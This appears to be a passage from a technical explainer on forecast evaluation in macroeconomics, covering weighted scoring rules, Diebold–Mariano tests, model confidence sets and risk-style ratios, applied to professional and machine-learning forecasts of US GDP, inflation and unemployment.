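Scoring only recessions means setting w to 1 when growth is negative and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes growth has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 gives a recession a 16% chance. This forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all the probability below zero, as if a recession were certain. That makes the density 6.3 times as high at every negative value, which adds 1.84 nats to the score in each quarter of negative growth. The forecast isn't penalized when the economy grows, because those quarters have a weight of 0.

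The effect is strongest for variables that are hard to predict, which include most macroeconomic ones. If the signal is strong enough, the honest forecaster scores better even on the extreme outcomes. Selecting quarters by the forecast instead of the outcome is also safe, for example by using only quarters when the benchmark gave a recession at least a 20% chance.

Two kinds of weighted score emphasise the tail and remain proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on the thresholds:

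∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

With w(z) equal to 1 below zero and 0 above, this weighted score adds up the errors only at negative growth rates, but in every quarter. The censored likelihood score applies the same idea to the log score. It equals the ordinary log score when GDP shrinks, and minus the log of the probability the forecaster gave to growth when GDP grows. In an ordinary quarter, the narrow density scores 0.02, the wide one scores 0.17, and a forecaster who always gives recession a 90% chance scores 2.30. In the simulation, both weighted scores rank the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

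These scores can still mislead if the threshold is too extreme. When no outcome lies beyond it, the forecast with the lower tail probability gets the better score, even if that probability is wrong. In the simulation with a heavy upper tail and 100 outcomes, raising the threshold made the tests favour the wrong, thin-tailed forecast more often. The same problem can arise when the evaluation window contains only one recession.

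### An experiment on US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues also ran the comparison on real data, forecasting quarterly US GDP growth and inflation in the GDP price index from 1985 to mid-2011 with the data vintage available at each date. The four models were an autoregression with constant variance, an autoregression whose coefficients and volatility drift over time, and vector autoregressions (VARs) of both kinds. The VARs also included unemployment and a short-term interest rate.

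They then repeated the scoring on the extreme quarters alone, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, which were about a tenth of the sample. The table shows the results one quarter ahead, with the tail-weighted CRPS in the last column:

| Model | CRPS, all | Log score, all | CRPS, extremes | Log score, extremes | Tail-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth** | | | | | |
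| Autoregression | 0.330 | 1.044 | 0.654 | 1.626 | 0.062 |
| Drifting autoregression | 0.292 | 0.833 | 0.659 | 2.016 | 0.052 |
| VAR | 0.385 | 1.118 | 0.827 | 2.072 | 0.062 |
| Drifting VAR | 0.359 | 0.997 | 0.798 | 2.031 | 0.059 |
| **Inflation** | | | | | |
| Autoregression | 0.167 | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.484 | 0.026 |
| Drifting autoregression | 0.143 | 0.047 | 0.236 | 0.619 | 0.018 |
| VAR | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.203 | 0.424 | 0.027 |
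| Drifting VAR | 0.162 | 0.179 | 0.302 | 0.950 | 0.022 |

Over all quarters, the drifting autoregression was best on both scores for both variables, and it was also best four quarters ahead. Its advantage over the plain autoregression was unlikely to be due to chance in all but one case (p-values of 0.06 or less).

It lost that lead in the extreme quarters. The plain autoregression was best for GDP growth. For inflation, the plain VAR had the lowest CRPS and log score, although the paper's text names the autoregression as best for both variables. The models with constant variance generally had wider densities, which do well when only extremes count. The log scores use the normal approximation, which discards fat tails and may have understated the drifting models' performance in these quarters.

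Scoring only the extremes also made all four models seem better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. The tail-weighted CRPS put the drifting autoregression back in first place, though the differences were less significant than with the ordinary CRPS.

The scores also disagreed about one pair of models over the full sample. For GDP growth, the drifting VAR beat the plain autoregression on the log score but lost to it on the CRPS. Lerch and colleagues suspect that their VARs overfit, which would make the centre of the forecast less accurate, while the changing volatility probably improved its width.

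### When the measures disagree

The first step is to find the quarters responsible, by listing each quarter's gain over the benchmark under both scores, sorting by the log score and counting how many quarters account for the gap. Results by subperiod are a cruder substitute. For the US corporate bond spread, Ferreira and colleagues' skewed model had a total log score 3,237 nats worse than the version without skewness, but its CRPS was 9% better. The subperiods they report add up to a gain of about 340 nats, so a loss of nearly 3,600 must fall in 2015–2019, the only years they leave out. No financial crisis occurred in those years, so a density that had become far too narrow, or an error in computing the score, is a more likely cause than an economic shock.

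The second step is to ask which part of the density failed. The faults leave different traces:

| Fault | Point forecasts | 90% interval | PIT histogram | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Worse than the benchmark's | Often misses on one side | Sloped | Both worse |
| Width too small | About as good | Misses too often | U-shaped | Log score much worse, CRPS a little |
| Tail too thin | About as good | About right | Flat except for a few values at the very edge | Log score much worse in one or two quarters, CRPS hardly changed |

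The researcher can test the diagnosis by replacing one part of the model's density at a time. Suppose the model's density is normal with a centre of 2% and a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark's is normal with a centre of 1% and a standard deviation of 2, and growth is −3%. The model scores 13.42 and the benchmark 3.61. Giving the model the benchmark's centre reduces its score to 8.92, and giving it the benchmark's width reduces it to 4.74. Keeping the model's own centre and width but switching to the Student t curve from the log score example reduces it to 7.41. The width is the main fault here, though the effects of the three changes overlap and add up to more than the gap between the model and the benchmark.

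The researcher then has to score any fix over the whole evaluation window, because scoring it only on the quarters that prompted it would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

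## Testing a gain and measuring how steady it is

A model's gain over the benchmark in quarter t can be written as

rₜ = Lₜ(benchmark) − Lₜ(model)

L can be the log score, the CRPS or a squared forecast error, as long as lower is better. Over an evaluation window the gains form a series with average r̄. These two models have the same average gain over eight quarters:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
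|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2.2 | 0.1 |

Model B beats the benchmark in seven quarters, each time by more than model A does, and then scores 2.2 below it in the last. If these are log scores, B's density at the final outcome was about a ninth of the benchmark's.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

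The econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of an average gain in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally good, so the expected gain is zero. The test statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error:

DM = r̄ / √(LRV / T)

T is the number of quarters and LRV is the long-run variance of the gains:

LRV = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …

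Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γₖ is the covariance between gains k quarters apart. If gains in different quarters are uncorrelated, only γ₀ remains. If good quarters tend to follow good quarters, the covariances make the standard error larger, because the average is based on less independent evidence.

In a large sample, DM has a standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true, so a researcher rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the gains are uncorrelated, DM is 2.65 for model A and 0.30 for model B. With only eight quarters, the threshold should be nearer 2.4, which model A's DM still exceeds.

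The test assumes nothing about how the forecasts were made, so it works for surveys as well as neural networks. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains that it does require gains that are stationary and only weakly dependent, with an average that is roughly normal in large samples. Macroeconomic gains fit these conditions poorly. Gains that are small in calm years and very large in a crisis may be stationary over a century, but 52 quarters contain only one or two crises.

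In 2007 Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini adapted the test to densities by using the log score for L. They also allowed researchers to weight quarters by their outcomes, for example to emphasise the tails. Such weights reintroduce the forecaster's dilemma, which equal weights or the censored likelihood score avoid.

Amisano and Giacomini estimate the models on a rolling window of fixed length so that some estimation error always remains. The benchmark autoregression is a special case of many larger models. If a larger model's extra predictors are worthless and the estimation sample keeps growing, its forecasts converge on the benchmark's, the gains shrink towards zero and the normal approximation can fail. The five-target exercise uses an expanding window, as most macroeconomic comparisons do, so the approximation is less reliable there.

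### Overlapping forecasts

Four-quarter-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart share three of their four quarters of shocks. If the gains therefore have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters, their long-run variance is 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times their ordinary variance. The standard error of the average gain doubles, so 52 quarters give as much information about the average as 13 independent ones.

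Lerch and colleagues note that the errors of an ideal forecast h quarters ahead are correlated for at most h − 1 quarters, so the simplest variance estimator includes covariances only up to that lag. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, notes that this estimator can produce a negative variance. For forecasts two quarters ahead, a variance of 1 and an estimated covariance of −0.6 between neighbouring quarters give 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2, so the test statistic can't be computed.

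The usual remedy is to give distant covariances less weight. Bartlett weights decline linearly with the lag and keep the estimate from ever being negative. In this example they halve the covariance and give a variance of 0.4. Lerch and colleagues also describe an estimator that chooses the number of lags from the number of forecasts instead of the horizon. It uses lags up to the fourth root of that number, which means two lags for 52 quarters. It tends to produce larger variances and therefore smaller test statistics.

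Real forecasts are not ideal, so gains can be correlated from one quarter to the next even when forecasting one quarter ahead. For example, a model that misses the start of a recession often misses the next quarter too. The simplest estimator adds no covariances at that horizon, so it makes the gain look more certain than it is when such correlation is present.

### What fifty quarters can show

The test has little power over a window of 52 quarters. Suppose a model's average gain is a fifth of the standard deviation of its gains, and the gains are uncorrelated. The DM statistic is then around 1.44 on average, and the test has only a 30% chance of rejecting equal accuracy. An 80% chance would require about 196 quarters (49 years) or, with 52 quarters, an average gain of about 0.39 standard deviations.

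For GDP one quarter ahead over 2007–2019, none of the ten forecasters in Goulet Coulombe's four-variable exercise beats the autoregression with a test statistic of 1.96 or more. That includes kernel ridge regression, the most accurate of them.

A short sample also makes the test reject too often when the forecasts are equally good. The main cause is that the normal threshold treats the long-run variance as known, when a researcher can estimate it only roughly from a few dozen gains. *ForeComp* (2026) presents software for several versions of the test and compares them in simulations. Versions with the normal threshold over-rejected substantially in short samples.

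The oldest fix, by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold, multiplies DM by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and takes the threshold from a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 52 quarters, this reduces the statistic by 1% for forecasts one quarter ahead and by 7% for forecasts four quarters ahead. With the 13 quarters that some post-pandemic windows contain, the reduction at the longer horizon is 27%.

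Newer methods adjust the threshold for uncertainty in the variance estimate. The fixed-b approach treats the number of lags as a fixed fraction, b, of the sample. With Bartlett weights and b equal to a fifth, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.57. The fixed-m approach estimates the variance from a small number, m, of the slowest cycles in the gains. Both are fixed-smoothing methods, which kept the false rejection rate closer to 5% in the *ForeComp* simulations and had competitive power. Using more lags brings that rate even closer to 5% but reduces power.

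Profumo used both methods on the European Central Bank's survey, which had only 35 usable rounds from 2002 to 2010. The survey's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and GDP growth did not clearly beat simple benchmarks, and a random walk, which forecasts no change, sometimes did better. In a separate window of 20 rounds from 2008 to 2012, the survey came out ahead in the tests more often.

Hiraki and colleagues tested eight versions of their model on only the eight quarters of 2008 and 2009. For a wage index, they found p-values as low as 0.037. No version of the test is dependable with eight observations, and these p-values are probably too small because they are based on the normal distribution.

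#### Losses that have not happened yet

Small-sample corrections can't account for a forecast failure that the evaluation window doesn't include. Over the first seven quarters, model B's gains vary so little that its DM statistic is 15. Adding the eighth quarter lowers it to 0.30. A researcher who stopped after seven quarters would have found B's gain significant at any of the usual thresholds.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for forecasts of extreme percentiles. Until an outcome falls beyond one of the forecasts (a miss), the scores depend only on how wide the forecasts are, and the narrower one scores better every quarter by a steady amount. The paper shows that the Diebold–Mariano test then rejects equal accuracy with probability close to one, whichever forecast is better, while every valid test has almost no power. Even if a forecast of the 1st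 percentile is exactly right, there is a 59% chance of no miss in 52 quarters. The comparison therefore needs more misses, and more quarters help only to the extent that they include some.

#### Gains that change sign

The test can also miss real differences that cancel out. If a model is better in the first half of the sample and equally worse in the second, the expected average gain is zero and the test has no power. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) discusses an alternative, the fluctuation test of Giacomini and Barbara Rossi. This test computes the statistic over a moving window and checks whether it is ever large. It is less powerful than the ordinary test if the gain is constant. It rejects too often when the window is about a tenth of the sample, and it loses power with longer windows. A tenth of 52 quarters is only about five,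 so it is hard to choose a good window length for quarterly data.

### Many models at once

Testing each of ten models against the benchmark at the 5% level gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false discovery if the tests are independent. Hiraki and colleagues report 384 p-values for eight series over three periods. About 19 of these would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every model were as good as the benchmark.

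The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, treats all the models together and needs no benchmark. It works by elimination:

1. For each model, compute its average score minus the average across all the models still in the set, and divide by the standard error.
2. Find how large the biggest of these statistics would typically be if all the models were equally good, by resampling blocks of consecutive quarters.
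3. If the actual biggest statistic is larger than that, remove the model it belongs to and start again.
4. Stop when the remaining models could all be equally good.

In large samples, the set that remains contains the best model with the chosen probability, say 90%. We can identify a winner from the data if only one model remains, but not if many do.

Hiraki and colleagues computed 90% model confidence sets for nine models, including their benchmark, on 20 US series. Two horizons and two scores (squared errors and log scores) gave 80 sets, and the procedure eliminated a model in 33 of 720 possible cases. One version of their model stayed in all 80 sets, and the benchmark stayed in 72. The procedure removed the benchmark for some financial series, such as share prices one quarter ahead when scored by squared errors.

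They conclude that the models perform equally well for standard aggregates such as GDP, but staying in the model confidence set doesn't establish this. One static version's squared errors for GDP growth one quarter ahead were 122% larger than the benchmark's in 2008–2009, yet over the full period it stays in the set with a p-value of 1.000. The pandemic, when this version was 6% better than the benchmark, probably dominates the full-period result because the errors were so large.

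### Five measures of steadiness

Goulet Coulombe takes his measures from investment analysis. Three of them divide the favorable part of a series of gains by some measure of the unfavorable part.

The **Sharpe ratio** is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains:

Sharpe = r̄ / s, where s² = Σ (rₜ − r̄)² / (T − 1)

It penalises unexpectedly large gains as much as large losses. The **Sortino ratio** counts only the losses in the denominator:

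Sortino = r̄ / √[ (1/T) Σ min(rₜ, 0)² ]

The sum is divided by all T quarters, including those without a loss. The **Omega ratio** compares total gains with total losses:

Omega = Σ max(rₜ, 0) / Σ |min(rₜ, 0)|

**Maximum drawdown** depends on the order of the quarters. Let Rₜ be the running total of the gains, starting from zero, and Mₜ the highest value it has reached so far. The measure is then the largest fall from a peak:

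MaxDD = max (Mₜ − Rₜ)

For the two models in the example, the results are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Sortino ratio | 2.83 | 0.13 |
| Omega ratio | 9 | 1.4 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Drawdown adds information when losses cluster. Four gains of 0.6 followed by four losses of 0.5 produce a drawdown of 2.0. If the same gains and losses alternate, the drawdown is 0.5, but the other three measures don't change. A central bank can average out scattered failures, but if it relies on a model that fails for a whole year, it may well set policy wrongly.

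Omega and Sortino both divide the average gain, r̄, by a measure of the size of the losses. Omega equals 1 + r̄/D, where D is the average loss over all quarters. Sortino squares the losses before averaging them, so a few big losses lower it more than many small ones.

All three ratios become hard to interpret when the average gain is negative. In Goulet Coulombe's results for inflation after 2021, the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) had a worse average gain than the tree-based method LightGBM but a better Sortino ratio, at −0.84 against −0.94. The SPF's larger losses increased the denominator, which brought its ratio closer to zero.

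#### The Edge Ratio

The fifth measure compares a model with all its rivals instead of a fixed benchmark. In each quarter, the model's edge is the best score among the other models minus its own:

eₜ = min over the other models (Lₜ) − Lₜ(model)

A model's edge is positive only when it beats every rival. The Edge Ratio is the sum of the positive values divided by the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, multiplied by one less than the number of models. A model that always comes second has a ratio of zero, however good it is on average.

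The Edge Ratio rewards distinctiveness, which can be the opposite of steadiness. If models A and B are the only competitors, both have an Edge Ratio of 1. Adding the benchmark to the pool changes the ratios to 0.09 for A and 1.91 for B. In the last quarter, A beats B by 2.3 but beats the benchmark, now its closest competitor, by only 0.1. B is still the best model in the other seven quarters.

Goulet Coulombe warns that the Edge Ratio depends on the pool. He also expects a ratio of 1 if no model has a special advantage, assuming that wins and defeats are equally large on average. They usually aren't, because a win is measured against the runner-up and a defeat against the winner. If the losses of ten equally good models were independent draws from the same normal distribution, each model would have a ratio of about 0.31. A ratio of 0.5 in a pool of ten is therefore fairly good.

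### The Sharpe ratio and the test statistic

The Sharpe ratio is closely related to the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If the gains are uncorrelated over time, every covariance after γ₀ is zero and the long-run variance is just s². Then

DM = r̄ / √(s²/T) = √T × r̄/s = √T × Sharpe

The DM statistic and the Sharpe ratio therefore rank models identically over the same window. But DM grows with the length of the window while the Sharpe ratio settles at a fixed value, so a steady but tiny gain becomes significant on the DM test if the window is long enough.

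Positive autocorrelation breaks the equality by increasing the long-run variance. Goulet Coulombe interprets this as a penalty for persistence, which suits institutions that fear long runs of failure. But it penalizes only models with a positive average gain. If a model fails persistently, its statistic is negative, and autocorrelation makes the failure look milder by moving the statistic towards zero.

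Neither the Sharpe ratio nor the DM statistic is a safe target when building a model. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 around a centre that the model knows exactly, and the benchmark's forecast is half a point from that centre. In squared errors, the model's average gain is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.25. A cautious forecast that moves only a tenth of the way from the benchmark to the centre has an average gain of 0.0475 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.475. The cautious forecast is much less accurate, but over 52 quarters its DM statistic would be around 3.4, compared with 1.8 for the model. Goulet Coulombe suggests training models to maximise a ratio such as Sortino directly. Without a minimum average gain, this would push the models towards copying the benchmark.

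Some caution does help, however. If model B's gains are differences in log score, an equally weighted pool of B and the benchmark loses 0.59 in the eighth quarter, while B alone loses 2.2. The pool's average gain is 0.13, compared with 0.10 for B, and its Sortino ratio is 0.65, compared with 0.13.

### Professional forecasters and machine learning on GDP

Goulet Coulombe applied the measures to the point forecasts in his four-variable exercise. The average gains in his tables are shares of the benchmark's mean squared error, so 0.20 means an error 20% smaller than the autoregression's. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, the main results were:

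| Forecaster | Average gain | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Edge | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.29 | 0.44 | 2.85 | 4.03 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| TabPFN (pretrained) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| SPF | 0.19 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 3.78 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
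| Factor model | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.85 | −0.03 |

The neural network gains slightly more than the survey on average, but the survey is much steadier. Kernel ridge regression beats the survey on average gain, Sortino and Omega, so the survey isn't the steadiest on every measure. The factor model gains nothing on average but sometimes beats every other forecaster by a wide margin, which explains its high Edge Ratio.

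The network's lead over the survey also depends on squaring the errors. With absolute errors, the survey's average gain is 0.07 and the network's is 0.04. Much of the network's advantage probably comes from a few quarters with very large errors, most likely in the financial crisis. On absolute errors, ridge regression, a linear method, has the highest average gain and Sortino ratio.

These differences are also uncertain. Even if the gains were uncorrelated and normally distributed, a Sharpe ratio from 51 quarters would have a standard error of about 0.15, so 0.47 and 0.30 are not far apart. Goulet Coulombe presents the ratios as descriptive and reports no significance tests for them.

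His printed Sortino and Omega ratios don't fit his formulas. When the average gain is positive, Sortino can't be larger than Omega minus 1, because the root mean square of the losses is at least as large as their average. Yet TabPFN's forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead after the pandemic have a Sortino ratio of 9.43 and an Omega of 9.09. The calculation may have subtracted the average loss before squaring. If so, his formula would give Sortino ratios of about 1.5 for the survey and 0.8 for the neural network in the table above, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

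The reported drawdowns are negative and often smaller in magnitude than a single bad quarter would produce, so they are probably fractions of the previous peak. If so, a model that loses heavily before it builds up any gains has a very large drawdown. For GDP growth, LightGBM's drawdown is −12.2 and the survey's is −0.13. This gap partly reflects the order of their good and bad quarters.

#### Checking the test statistics

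The relation between DM and the Sharpe ratio provides another check. For the SPF in the table, the Sharpe ratio of 0.47 over 51 quarters implies a DM of √51 × 0.47 = 3.36, but the printed figure is 1.56. The survey's gains have a first-order autocorrelation of 0.25. If the correlation fades at the usual rate, to 0.25² after two quarters and so on, the long-run variance is 1.67 times the ordinary one and DM should be 2.60. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts one quarter ahead:

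| Forecast | Sharpe | √51 × Sharpe | Autocorrelation | DM expected with it | DM printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, SPF | 0.47 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 2.60 | 1.56 |
| GDP, neural network | 0.30 | 2.14 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, HNN | 0.36 | 2.57 | 0.02 | 2.52 | 1.40 |
| Unemployment, LGB+ | 0.69 | 4.93 | 0.04 | 4.73 | 1.86 |

First-order autocorrelation explains less than half of the gap for the survey and almost none of it for the HNN or for LGB+, the method that combines trees with linear terms. Correlations at longer lags could explain the rest, but they would have to be large. For the survey, these correlations would need to add up to about 1.6, for example 0.26 at each of six more lags. A different variance estimator or a small-sample adjustment could also explain the gap, but the paper gives too little detail to tell which explanation is right.

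The choice affects whether the survey's gain over the autoregression is significant at the 5% level. It would be with a statistic of 3.36 or 2.60, but it is not with 1.56. A researcher who publishes these statistics should state the number of lags, the weights and the threshold.

### Unemployment, inflation and the change of regime

Unemployment four quarters ahead shows how far a large gain and a significant one can differ. The post-pandemic results cover the 13 quarters from the start of 2022:

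| Forecaster | Average gain, 2007–2019 | Sortino | DM | Average gain, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.48 | 6.14 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| LGB+ | 0.25 | 1.98 | 1.94 | −1.42 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 4.82 | 2.83 | −1.11 |
| Neural network | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| SPF | 0.16 | 2.16 | 3.58 | 0.76 |

Before the pandemic, TabPFN's average gain was three times the survey's, but of these five, only the survey and the random forest had significant gains. The random forest and the neural network had nearly the same average gain, but the forest's Sortino ratio was more than nine times as high.

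That steadiness did not last. After the pandemic, the random forest's mean squared error was more than twice the autoregression's, while the neural network beat the autoregression. A Sortino ratio reflects only the losses in the window it covers, and the forest's earlier window had no period like 2022, when indicators pointed to a recession that never came. The estimates for these 13 quarters are also rough, since the forest's reported autocorrelation is 1.08 and a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

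Inflation one quarter ahead turned the ranking upside down. The later window here starts in 2021 and has 17 quarters:

| Forecaster | Average gain, 2007–2019 | Sortino | Average gain, 2021–2025 | Sortino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 0.25 | 1.21 | −1.54 | −0.84 |
| HNN | 0.22 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| LGB+ | 0.19 | 1.61 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.07 | 0.25 | −0.39 | −0.62 |
| Kernel ridge regression | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
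| TabPFN | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.59 |

Goulet Coulombe writes that the HNN was the only model to keep a positive average gain after 2021, but his detailed results show a slightly larger gain for kernel ridge regression. The HNN is the only one of the eleven forecasters with a positive gain in both periods. Its test statistic in the later period is 0.18, which is very weak evidence that it beat the autoregression.

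The survey had the worst average gain of all eleven after 2021, with a mean squared error about two and a half times the benchmark's. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the survey is hard to beat because it rarely fails badly. That fits 2007–2019 well but not the inflation surge, which is the kind of episode central banks worry about most. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe describes the survey's performance as solid in both periods, except for inflation. The survey's forecasts of GDP growth are another exception. After the pandemic, their RMSE was 20% above the autoregression's one quarter ahead and 31% above it two quarters ahead.

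The survey's gains did remain steadier for housing starts. One quarter ahead, from 2021 to 2025, the alternating version of LGB+ had an average gain of 0.31 and the survey had 0.30, but the survey's Sortino ratio was 2.13, compared with 0.95 for LGB+.

Goulet Coulombe suggests that the survey is steady because professionals can use judgement to account for circumstances that no dataset records. His results can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is averaging. The survey forecast is the median of dozens of individual forecasts, which removes many individual mistakes, whereas each machine-learning method is scored on its own. Scoring the median of the machine-learning forecasts over the same quarters would be a fairer comparison and would help to separate the two explanations.

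## Comparing models target by target

The comparison with professional forecasters covered only point forecasts, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also scored densities in the five-target exercise. The model with the smallest errors often does not have the best density. The first table gives average log scores for 2007–2019, with each model's RMSE in brackets. Lower is better for both. The RMSE is relative to that of an autoregression with constant variance, so 0.83 means errors 17% smaller. Log scores are comparable only within a row because the targets have different units.

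| Target, quarters ahead | HNN | BART | DeepAR | Network with GARCH | Bayesian linear | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | −3.93 (0.83) | −3.88 (0.86) | −3.18 (0.92) | −3.80 (0.93) | −3.69 (0.89) | −3.75 (1.01) |
| GDP, 4 | −3.70 (0.90) | −3.70 (0.88) | −2.83 (1.07) | −3.52 (0.88) | −3.59 (0.91) | −3.04 (0.99) |
| Unemployment, 4 | −0.17 (0.74) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.23 (0.85) | 0.06 (0.69) | 0.19 (0.82) | 0.47 (0.97) |
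| Inflation, 1 | −3.63 (0.94) | −2.91 (1.07) | −3.57 (1.02) | −3.82 (0.95) | −3.60 (1.05) | −3.26 (1.11) |
| Share returns, 1 | −1.55 (0.96) | −1.28 (0.92) | −1.34 (1.02) | −1.27 (1.09) | −1.25 (0.98) | −1.35 (0.94) |
| Housing starts, 1 | −1.14 (0.99) | −0.98 (0.96) | 0.07 (1.06) | −1.08 (1.01) | −1.16 (0.96) | −1.15 (0.99) |
| Housing starts, 4 | −0.88 (1.03) | −1.10 (0.98) | 0.22 (1.05) | −0.99 (1.09) | −1.02 (1.03) | −1.05 (0.96) |

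The second table covers 2007–2022, without 2020 for GDP and unemployment:

| Target, quarters ahead | HNN | BART | DeepAR | Network with GARCH | Bayesian linear | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | −3.87 (0.85) | −3.71 (0.92) | −3.23 (0.93) | −3.63 (0.96) | −3.63 (0.94) | −3.69 (1.00) |
| GDP, 4 | −3.61 (0.85) | −3.55 (0.81) | 1.27 (0.99) | −3.36 (1.46) | −3.51 (0.95) | −3.05 (0.98) |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.03 (0.70) | 0.82 (0.71) | 2.91 (0.73) | 0.34 (2.20) | 0.30 (0.70) | 0.70 (0.88) |
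| Inflation, 1 | −3.41 (1.14) | −1.30 (0.96) | −3.52 (0.93) | −3.47 (1.17) | −3.33 (1.23) | −3.32 (1.00) |
| Share returns, 1 | −1.52 (0.93) | −1.34 (0.89) | −1.13 (1.06) | −1.32 (1.04) | −1.29 (0.96) | −1.39 (0.92) |
| Housing starts, 1 | −1.07 (0.86) | −0.67 (0.93) | −0.05 (0.97) | −0.93 (0.87) | −0.92 (0.99) | −1.15 (1.00) |
| Housing starts, 4 | −0.66 (1.01) | −0.75 (0.99) | 0.35 (1.04) | −0.66 (1.13) | −0.83 (1.07) | −1.06 (0.96) |

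These rows cover seven of the ten combinations of target and horizon. Scores for the other three (unemployment one quarter ahead, and inflation and share returns four quarters ahead) appear under their targets below.

HNN has the best log score in three rows of the first table and ties with BART for the best in a fourth. In the second table, it leads in four of the seven rows. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that HNN fares well "in all cases", which overstates its results. It never performs disastrously, but the AR beats it on housing starts at both horizons and in both windows, and simpler or cruder models beat it on inflation.

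Small gaps between models mean little. HNN leads BART by only 0.05 nats per quarter for GDP one quarter ahead, or 2.6 nats over 52 quarters, and a single bad quarter could reverse that. The AR column reports the better of two autoregressions for each target, which gives the benchmark a slight advantage.

### Separating the centre from the width

For correctly calibrated normal densities, smaller errors alone improve the average score by the logarithm of the ratio of the RMSEs. Subtracting that amount from a model's actual gain over the AR leaves a remainder, which covers the width, its timing and the shape of the tails. For some of the more telling cases:

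| Case | Gain over the AR | Share due to the centre | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter, HNN | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| GDP, 1 quarter, Bayesian linear | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| GDP, 1 quarter, DeepAR | −0.57 | 0.09 | −0.66 |
| GDP, 4 quarters, HNN | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters, BART | −0.18 | 0.26 | −0.44 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter, network with GARCH | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
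| Share returns, 1 quarter, HNN | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter, HNN, 2007–2022 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.23 |

All the rows except the last are for 2007–2019. The arithmetic is rough, because a model whose large errors fall in quarters when its forecast uncertainty was high is penalized less for them than its RMSE implies. Still, it separates models that forecast badly from models whose forecast uncertainty doesn't match the size of their errors, and most of the failures in the two tables are of the second kind.

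Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also report an R² for the widths, which is the share of the variation in the size of the forecast errors that the predicted standard deviations explain. An R² of zero means the widths track the size of the errors no better than a constant would, and a negative R² means they do worse.

### GDP growth

One quarter ahead, HNN scores −3.93 before the pandemic and the AR −3.75, so HNN's density at the outcome was typically about 20% higher. HNN's more accurate point forecasts can account for all of that lead. Its widths were also informative, with an R² of 0.30 against −0.23 for the AR, but they added little to the score beyond the gain from smaller errors. The Bayesian linear model has clearly better point forecasts than the AR but a worse log score. The R² of its widths is −1.23, and it is negative for every target and window that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues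 report. A regression with almost 600 predictors leaves small errors in its estimation sample, so a variance fitted to those errors is a poor guide to later errors.

Four quarters ahead, the AR falls far behind, at −3.04 against −3.70 for HNN and BART, though its RMSE is only about 10% higher than theirs. The log score gap totals 34 nats over the window and probably comes mostly from the 2008–2009 recession. An autoregression forecasting late 2008 from late 2007 had made only small errors for years, so its density stayed narrow. The models with hundreds of predictors at least had data showing that credit conditions had changed.

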